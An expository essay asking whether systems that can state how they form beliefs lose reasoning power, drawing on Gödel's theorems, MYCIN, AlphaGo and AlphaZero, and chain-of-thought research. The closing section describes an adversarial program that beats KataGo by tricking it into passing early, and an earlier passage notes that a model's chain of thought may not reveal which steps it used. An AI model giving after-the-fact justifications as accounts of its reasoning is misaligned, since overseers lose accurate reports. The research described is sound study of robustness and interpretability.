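# Does a reasoning system lose power when it can state how it forms its beliefs?

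## What it means for a system to know how it forms its beliefs

Any system that draws conclusions has a belief-forming procedure, which is the rules or computation that take it from its inputs to what it asserts or acts on. "Belief" here does not imply consciousness. In this sense, a thermostat that switches the heating on has concluded that the room is cold. A person can write the whole procedure for some systems on a page, but for others neither a person nor the system itself can do so. The question is whether a system that can state exactly how it forms its beliefs must reason worse, or fail more easily, than one that cannot.

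People ask this because the strongest AI systems are neural networks, which learn their procedure from data. Engineers choose only how the network learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what such models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Older programs were easier to read. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could display the rule it had just applied. Kulveit observes in *Limits to Legibility* that the tree search inside the Go program AlphaGo is also easy to follow, unlike the neural network that works beside it. The readable systems have mostly been the weaker ones, but it is much less clear whether they had to be.

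### Four kinds of self-knowledge

"Knowing one's own procedure" can mean at least four things. A system holds a *self-description* when it has an exact specification of its procedure, such as its program code. It gives a *self-report* when it answers a question about how it reached a conclusion, and the report may be true or false. *Self-certification* is more demanding, because the system must know or prove that it is *sound*, meaning that everything it asserts is true. A system is *legible* when a person or another program can read, follow and check its procedure; otherwise it is *opaque*.

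A ten-line thermostat program shows how these differ. The program reads a sensor and runs the heater whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees. Anyone who has the code can follow it, so the thermostat is legible, but it has no other kind of self-knowledge because no instruction examines the program itself. If the maker adds a display that shows "heating because the room is below 20" whenever the heater runs, the thermostat gives a true self-report. The display will misstate the rule if a technician later changes the threshold to 18 without updating the message. The heater will still work, and a visitor who checks on a cold morning will notice nothing wrong.

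Next, the maker stores the program's full listing in the thermostat's memory and adds a button that prints it. The thermostat now has a self-description. If the maker then scrambles the program into a million lines of equivalent code and stores those instead, the self-description is just as exact, but the program is no longer legible. The thermostat has no self-certification in either case. For that, it would have to establish that the room is cold whenever the heater runs, and it can't tell from its own code whether the sensor is hanging in a draught.

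The display also shows that a true self-report need not come from self-inspection. The thermostat's message was right because an engineer wrote it correctly. This matters for language models because a model may describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge about language models. The "privileged access hypothesis", as Barez and colleagues call it, is the stronger idea that a model can access facts about its own computation that an outside observer could not reliably infer from its behaviour.

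Legibility depends on the reader, and researchers have not agreed on which reader to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts two earlier definitions. Kirchner and colleagues ask how well a weak checker can catch a model's bad answers, while Emmons and colleagues ask whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. A proof of a million tiny steps could meet the first definition but not the second, because a program can check it easily but a person can't follow it. Legible reasoning can be wrong under either definition. The blogger Elizabeth, in *epistemic legibility* (2022), makes up a figure for English GDP in 1700, attaches a named method and a source to it, and calls the result very legible and probably wrong. Legibility still helps in such cases because someone can say what the error is.

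### Power and brittleness

Reasoning power is the range and difficulty of the problems a system can solve. The comparison is clear for formal theories in logic, where one theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and more. For trained models, researchers mostly rely on averages. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, on average, over a large body of examples.

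Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, set a far stricter test. Their human-level reasoner must have some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A system that beat all humans at everything except one contrived puzzle, which a person can solve and it never can, would fail this test, though that failure would barely change its average score over thousands of problems. Much of the disagreement about how much power a system loses through self-knowledge comes from people having different tests in mind.

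A system is brittle when it is prone to being wrong without warning on inputs slightly outside those its design or training covered, or on inputs an opponent has chosen. A system that answers "don't know" to a strange input gives up some power, but it is not brittle. The thermostat is brittle even though it is readable, because a lamp next to the sensor will keep the heating off while the house freezes. Anyone who has read the listing can predict this failure.

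A model can do well on tests and still be brittle. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on features that generalise and the other on "brittle shortcuts". Unless somebody can examine the models' internal workings, the difference shows only when the inputs change.

### Three answers

One answer is that logic forces the trade-off. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, on their definitions, a system cannot be a human-level reasoner if it never makes a false claim and its users assume that it never does. Another answer is that the trade-off comes from engineering and can change. Gao and colleagues found that removing most of the connections inside a language model made it easier to understand but less capable, and that this trade-off improved in larger models. A third answer is that there is no general trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine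 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes the same position, but grants that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is about soundness and the assumption of soundness, and it holds whether or not anyone can read the system. The other two answers are about whether people can read it. Even if no powerful reasoner could certify itself, people might still be able to read one in full.

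### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The answer from logic goes back to a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel on formal systems, also called formal theories. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. This makes it about as legible as a procedure can be. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is worthless because it proves every statement.

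Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, which allows a system whose statements are about numbers to prove things about itself. Checking a proof becomes a calculation with code numbers, so a system F with enough arithmetic can express "there is a proof in F of the formula with code number x", which logicians write as Prov(x). This amounts to a self-description, since F can now express its own rules.

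The other ingredient is a sentence that refers to itself. An everyday version is the instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it will print the whole instruction, including the quotation. The instruction contains a piece of text and an operation that turns that text into the whole instruction, so it doesn't have to contain itself, which would be impossible.

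The formal construction, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, works in the same way:

- Take any property A that F can express.
- Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the blank of formula number x gives a sentence with property A".
- B has a code number of its own, say k. Put k into the blank of B, and call the resulting sentence D.
- D amounts to "putting k into the blank of formula number k gives a sentence with property A". But formula number k is B, and putting k into B gives D.

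So F proves that D holds if and only if D has property A. This means only that the two statements are true or false together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns against reading too much into the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property.

Now let A be "not provable in F". The construction yields a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if not Prov(code of G)". Suppose F proved G. Proofs are checkable, so F would also prove that G is provable, and from that it would prove not-G, making F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which is half of Gödel's first theorem. F can also carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Hence no consistent formal system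 with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Soundness implies consistency, so F cannot prove its own soundness either. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that for a given statement A, F can prove "if F proves A, then A is true" only when it already proves A, in which case the assurance adds nothing.

The theorem concerns only what can be proved within F. A different system can prove that F is consistent, as Gerhard Gentzen showed for standard arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that standard arithmetic cannot prove. The theorem also does not apply to very weak systems, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Gödel's argument requires F to be able to describe itself, and shows that F cannot also prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) makes the same distinction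 for idealised knowing machines. It constructs a machine that knows its exact code but not its own truthfulness, whereas Reinhardt and others had shown that such a machine cannot know both.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are more than machines, because a human can see that G is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that this argument fails. G is true if F is consistent, and humans have no general ability to tell which systems are consistent.

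Panigrahy and Sharan turn that "if" into an explicit assumption. In the simplest version of their proof, an AI system called A examines programs and either gives a verdict on whether they always halt or abstains. They write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always halts, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops at once. If A is never wrong, it cannot answer that the program always halts, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be certain that the program halts, but A can never output that verdict. The proof is correct, but the human's advantage comes entirely from trusting A. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could reach the same conclusion just as easily. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim, as Lucas did, that humans outdo every machine, and they accept that looser definitions of accuracy, trust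 and human-level reasoning might be compatible.

### What is inside a language model

A neural network is a very long calculation. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that stay fixed from one use to the next. The numbers that the calculation produces along the way for a particular input are its *activations*. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Most are transformers, a design from 2017 that keeps a running list of numbers for each token and adds to it layer by layer. If h stands for these lists, a layer does the following, leaving aside some rescaling:

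h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the list at each position separately. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Since every token it writes becomes input for the next pass, the model can use the text as scratch paper. Researchers first prompted models to do this, and later strengthened the behaviour with training that rewards good reasoning.

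The weights specify the network exactly, and anyone with the file can print them. A model with access to that file would hold a self-description, much as the scrambled thermostat does. But the description is hard to interpret, because a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore search for *circuits*, small parts of a network that carry out some identified behaviour by themselves. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour, which is impressive for reverse engineering but still falls short of a written-out procedure.

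A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer, even though the text is in plain language. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered to the answer, and then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the wording alone. This was fairly easy when the answer was wrong but almost impossible when it was right, so a reader can understand every sentence of a correct solution and still not know which ones the model needed.

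### Four questions for any system

Thermostats, formal theories and language models have so little in common that a comparison needs fixed questions:

1. What can the system say about its own procedure, and is it true?
2. Who else can read that procedure: its makers, any trained person, another program, or nobody?
3. How well does the system reason, and by which yardstick?
4. How does it fail, and could someone who had read the procedure have predicted the failure?

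## MYCIN, an expert system that could explain its conclusions

A doctor who suspects meningitis often has to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise on that choice. It was an early expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' retrospective, reports that the team assumed physicians would not take advice from a program they couldn't question. Doctors consult colleagues partly to learn, and the law expects them to understand the drugs they prescribe. The team therefore planned for explanations from the start.

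### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules, which the team wrote with infectious disease specialists, and about 1,000 further facts in tables. Rule 9 is typical: if the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes one common cause of meningitis.

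The 0.8 is a certainty factor. It measures how much the evidence strengthens the conclusion, and for favourable evidence the designers meant it to approximate

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence e, and P(h given e) is the probability afterwards. This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 0.4 of the 0.5 that was in doubt, so its factor is 0.8. A second rule works on whatever doubt is left: factors of 0.8 and 0.5 for the same conclusion combine to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Two rules of 0.1 reach only 0.19, and MYCIN disregarded conclusions that had not passed 0.2.

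In practice the specialists could not supply proper probabilities. Their numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, and the builders later conceded that their justification from probability theory was flawed. A doctor who read "strongly suggestive evidence" on the screen could not tell how much of the 0.8 behind that phrase reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger.

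To reach a diagnosis, MYCIN started from a goal, such as the identity of the organism, and collected every rule that drew a conclusion about it. Each condition in those rules that MYCIN could not yet confirm became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could settle a point, MYCIN asked the doctor. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. MYCIN's builders were somewhat surprised that this simple and familiar method, called backward chaining, could match experts.

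### Typing WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation. After 14 questions, MYCIN prompted the user to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN explained that the answer would help to determine the organism's category and displayed Rule 37. It listed the conditions already established, which were that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The user typed WHY again, and MYCIN explained that the category would help to identify the organism, using Rule 3.

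The user then typed HOW and the number of the condition about oxygen. MYCIN cited Rule 27, which had assigned a certainty of 0.8 to the organism being able to grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 to it being unable to grow in oxygen. When the user asked HOW about the stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN took these answers from a tree it built as it ran, which recorded its goals and the rules it had tried under each one. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. The rules used 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a sentence. Unlike the thermostat's display, MYCIN's explanation came from the rule it was running, so editing Rule 37 changed both the advice and the explanation.

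This protection covered only the rules. MYCIN could not read the code of its interpreter, which selected and ran the rules. Programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into the explanation routines by hand, and those routines could go out of date. The team also first wrote the drug selection as ordinary code, and at that stage MYCIN could not justify a prescription the way it justified a diagnosis.

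### The 1979 evaluation

An early trial of MYCIN gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the trial was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported a more careful trial. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added to these prescriptions the treatment each patient had actually received.

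Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for every case. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription, or that a program had written one of the ten.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
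| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. Such a small lead over ten cases is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists, but not that it beat them. The judges also often disagreed with one another. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and most of the judges who objected wanted two drugs.

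Yu and colleagues credit part of the result to MYCIN's thoroughness. Five of the seven missed organisms in the table come from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, in which a week of headache before admission was a subtle clue. MYCIN checked such risk factors systematically. It also prescribed more selectively than the treating physicians, who missed no organisms but tended to give several broad-spectrum drugs at once.

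### At the edge of the rules

All ten patients had the kind of illness that MYCIN's rules covered. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more interested in cases outside a system's rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not detect when a problem is beyond their limits.

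McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first, since cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that MYCIN also accepted the information when McCarthy entered that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus.

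MYCIN failed less seriously on new bacteria. Researchers came to understand *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after the team had finished MYCIN, and the program responded to unfamiliar names with "unrecognized response". This limited its power, but the doctor could see the limitation, whereas the cholera advice looked like any other recommendation. Someone who had read the rules could have predicted that advice, because the rules covered choosing antibiotics but not keeping the patient alive in the meantime.

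### Rules without reasons

A second weakness appeared when William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, used its rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show students the rules but not explain why they were right. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a book chapter edited from Clancey's 1983 analysis, traces this to what the rule writers had left out.

One of MYCIN's rules prohibited prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN stored only the age and the prohibition. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when an infection could kill the child, because stained teeth matter less. MYCIN could display the rule but had no basis for judging when to break it. In mathematical logic, too, a system can represent its own rules without being able to prove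 that they are sound.

Other omissions were harder to see. A rule about alcoholism required the patient to be over 17, which looks like medical evidence but only prevents MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. Nothing in MYCIN stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. When MYCIN considered one possibility before another, it was often because somebody had typed in that rule first. In practice, MYCIN was easiest to understand for the people who had written it. They eventually decided against publishing the rules for doctors and students because the rules were "not readable as text".

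Clancey partly repaired this with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis by tying each one to a step in the course of an infection, such as how the organism enters the body. But when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. As a student, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

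### Cyc and the missing common sense

The team stopped work on MYCIN's medical knowledge in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared, and never tried the program on hospital wards. Few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions, and the computers that could run it were too expensive. With the medical rules removed, MYCIN's framework supported systems for lung tests, electronics and tax advice. Each system needed new rules, and getting them from experts was so slow that researchers called the problem the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

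In 1984 Douglas Lenat began building Cyc, a single enormous collection of everyday knowledge that he thought could fix both the bottleneck and the brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explain the idea in *CYC* with a rule that any medical program might contain: if the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the answer is yes, then the patient has it. People see at once how this can go wrong, but to an expert system "ask" is only the name of a function. Cyc would link the word to general facts about communication and memory, such as the fact that two people communicate only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to tell. By negating such facts, Cyc could list exceptions that no doctor had entered: the patient misunderstood the question, misremembered, or did not want to tell the truth.

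The plan was for people to write enough of this knowledge by hand that, from the mid-1990s, Cyc could gather the rest itself by reading and machine learning. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd knew they had "little chance of success" but saw no alternative. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls the project a failure after 40 years, 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, though the secrecy of Lenat's company makes it hard for outsiders to judge Cyc's abilities. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes some of Cyc's commercial work, a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and give the chain of reasoning behind each choice. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new resource of this kind.

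Language models learned medicine from text, without anyone writing rules for each disease. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises where the diagnostician had to request each finding and test. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 80 percent correctly. Experienced physicians, working without colleagues or reference books, averaged 20 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with MYCIN's 65 percent, which measured approval of prescriptions. The o3 system's advantage over MYCIN is mainly breadth, since MYCIN chose from 120 organisms and the journal's cases come from across medicine.

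### Legibility or hand-writing?

The cholera case suggests that MYCIN's readability did not make it narrower than the language model, which is opaque and broad. If someone had scrambled MYCIN's rules into unreadable code that gave the same answers, it would still have recommended only tetracycline. One more readable rule, about replacing lost fluids, would have improved the advice. The advice fell short because nobody had written that rule, and nobody could write one for every such case.

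Lenat and his colleagues began their 1985 article by observing that large programs of every kind break down on problems their builders did not foresee. Much of that software is hard for anyone but its programmer to follow, but this does not make it robust. Writing rules by hand also has a further limit, as shown by the physicians who could not justify their own rules. An interview captures only what an expert can put into words, while a program that learns from cases or texts can also pick up patterns that no expert has described.

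MYCIN's builders chose one simple rule format partly so that doctors could understand and change the rules, and they acknowledged a trade-off between simplicity and what a format can express. The format never suited choosing a combination of drugs well, because that meant comparing many alternatives. Clancey also doubted that one set of rules could serve both as efficient shortcuts and as a model of disease, because a student who always reasons from causes diagnoses slowly. But a program can store the causes separately and use them only when somebody asks or a case looks strange. Clancey's doubt is therefore an argument against putting everything in the same rules, and a much weaker argument against writing everything down.

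Even with 30 million rules, Cyc can't show whether a system loses power by being readable, because its rules were also written by hand. A fairer test would be a program that learns its rules from data and can still write them out.

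## Go programs, which play better than they can explain

Go programs partly provide such a test. They learn from games rather than from interviews with experts, and they can show part of how they choose a move, but nobody can write out the rest. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

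### A readable search and an unreadable network

AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and stronger successor from 2017, shows the design most clearly. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its neural network takes a board position s and returns two results:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates how likely the player to move is to win.

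A tree search then checks these first impressions by playing ahead. It starts from the current position and works down through possible moves and replies, each time following the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through it. The search tries moves with a high P early. U shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to a move only if the network rates the positions beyond it highly. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q for every move on the way there. During training, AlphaGo Zero repeated this process 1,600 times in about 0.4 seconds, and then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

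Anyone who knows the rules of Go can follow the search tree. A user who wonders why the program rejected a move can look up the replies it predicted and the position they led to. But if the user asks why that final position is bad, the program can give only a number from its network. A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* objects that the tree is far too large for anyone to read. The reply there is that the tree can be split into short sequences of board positions, each readable by itself, while the network's arithmetic can't be split this way.

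### How much each part contributes

Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning. They also rated AlphaGo Zero's network by itself, having it play whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, a similar program that also used human games | 4,858 |
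| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as the program that had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 rating points. If the rating scale holds over a gap that wide, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

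Some of those points are due to the network, because the search depends on its judgements. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same games and combined each with the same search, which is the readable part of the program. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer type added over 600 points, and merging the two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

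The two parts also depend on each other in training. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, and after each round, training moves the network's p closer to the move probabilities from the search and its v closer to the actual result. The network learns to predict immediately what the search takes 1,600 trips to compute. People can read the process that produced the network's judgement, but they can't recover the reasons for that judgement from the finished network.

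### Kulveit's argument against demanding reasons

Jan Kulveit, in *Limits to Legibility*, thinks human experts work much like AlphaGo. They can write down some of their reasoning step by step, but they experience the rest as a feeling about what will work. In his view, mastery of a field is often mostly this feeling, trained by long experience.

He adds that the mind often reaches a conclusion by one process and produces the argument for it by another. One sign is that people keep the conclusion after somebody refutes the argument. A programmer could easily make AlphaGo do the same by having it search for a few lines of play that happen to agree with the network's rating. A viewer might find these lines convincing and still have only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position as it did.

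Kulveit expects a strong norm of stating one's reasons to produce more of these after-the-fact arguments and worse decisions. A grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. People may also abandon a good judgement because they defended it badly. In his example, someone senses that a productivity system won't suit an acquaintance. When pressed for reasons, they mention some research they read about on Twitter, hear that the studies are weak, and back down. Kulveit would rather they said that the feeling came from meeting about a hundred similar people, and that such feelings had been right more than half the time. Others could then judge the feeling by its record, even though they couldn't inspect it.

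Kulveit calls the network the most important part of AlphaGo and warns that shifting computing effort from the network to the search would make the play worse. The Go ratings support this only in part. The experiment with different networks shows how much a search gains from better judgement, but the search itself was worth 2,130 points, so the part that is easy to state also contributed substantially.

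His argument also applies only when the need to explain a move affects which move is chosen. The grandmaster plays worse because he chooses moves by how well he can defend them. A program that chooses its move first and displays its tree afterwards loses only the time it takes to draw it. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, gives its users an estimate of the expected score for different moves, as a commenter on *Limits to Legibility* points out.

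Another commenter doubts that the comparison carries over to AI safety, where Kulveit thinks some of the main disagreements come from differences in "taste". Anyone can check a Go master's intuitions by looking at the many games the master has won. The commenter says there is no such check on intuitions about AI safety, and that arguments other people can examine are one of the few tools available. Kulveit replies that a thinker's past research and arguments also form a record, though it is harder to check than a chess player's.

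### When putting it into words does harm

Kulveit relies largely on his own experience, but the idea is much older. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. He had also observed that pianists who turn their attention to their fingers become confused and may have to stop.

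In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether giving reasons harms judgment. Students rated several strawberry jams, and those asked to analyse why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than the others did. A second experiment, about choosing college courses, had a similar result. Agreement with experts is a rough measure of a good choice, because a student may prefer a jam that experts dislike. Still, analysing their feelings gave the students no obvious reason to disagree more with the experts.

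Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They chose tasks that psychologists had found people do worse on when they think verbally, and compared models that wrote out a chain of thought with models that answered directly. In one task, a model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must decide whether new strings follow them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 36 percentage points lower on this task than GPT-4o answering directly, though part of that gap could reflect other differences between the two models. Chains of thought also lowered scores on recognising faces and on learning categories with exceptions, but had mixed effects on three other tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse.

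Research on newer models uses different tasks, but some of the harm persists. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped when a question depended on social context and the literal reading was wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers on questions about what other people know or intend. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the errors, which suggests that the extra reasoning was partly responsible.

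More reasoning still helps in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. So for models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence is mainly against overly long reasoning, and much less against writing any reasoning at all.

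These experiments also do not quite test self-knowledge, because in both cases the words changed the judgement. A model that writes a chain of thought does at least some of its work in the text, and the students who analysed their reasons seem to have formed new opinions from them. A system that made its judgement as before and then described it accurately would not risk changing it, though it might have no accurate description to give.

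### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's method to learn chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

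Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that humans did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they could write as a list of numbers v. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same tree. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the worse one, the method finds the v that

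minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The first expression adds up the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping that sum small sets most of them to zero, so v depends on only a few features. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the line it rejected. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The method needs both the search and the network because both decide AlphaZero's moves. A footnote in *Limits to Legibility* incorrectly describes AlphaZero's network as playing without a search.

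Most of the directions were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the student had to agree with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves, and to improve on new positions after studying examples. Selecting students alone eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts better than human games did.

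Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the remaining concepts. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The grandmaster who improved most went from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse for 2.

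This is a small study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. But they did learn something that helped them predict a stronger player's moves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans can't learn what AlphaZero knows.

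But the grandmasters learned it from examples. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without that advance, White would have been lost. A person can explain this plan in a few sentences. The general concept linking it to the other puzzles is much harder to explain, and the method does not supply a written description. Schut and colleagues wrote their own and warned that it might not capture the whole idea. The grandmasters got better at using the concept even though neither they nor AlphaZero could fully state it.

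### A simple strategy that beats KataGo

KataGo is a good test of whether a system becomes more reliable by giving up readability. It follows AlphaZero's design, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the moves it made itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but could not see the weights.

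The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

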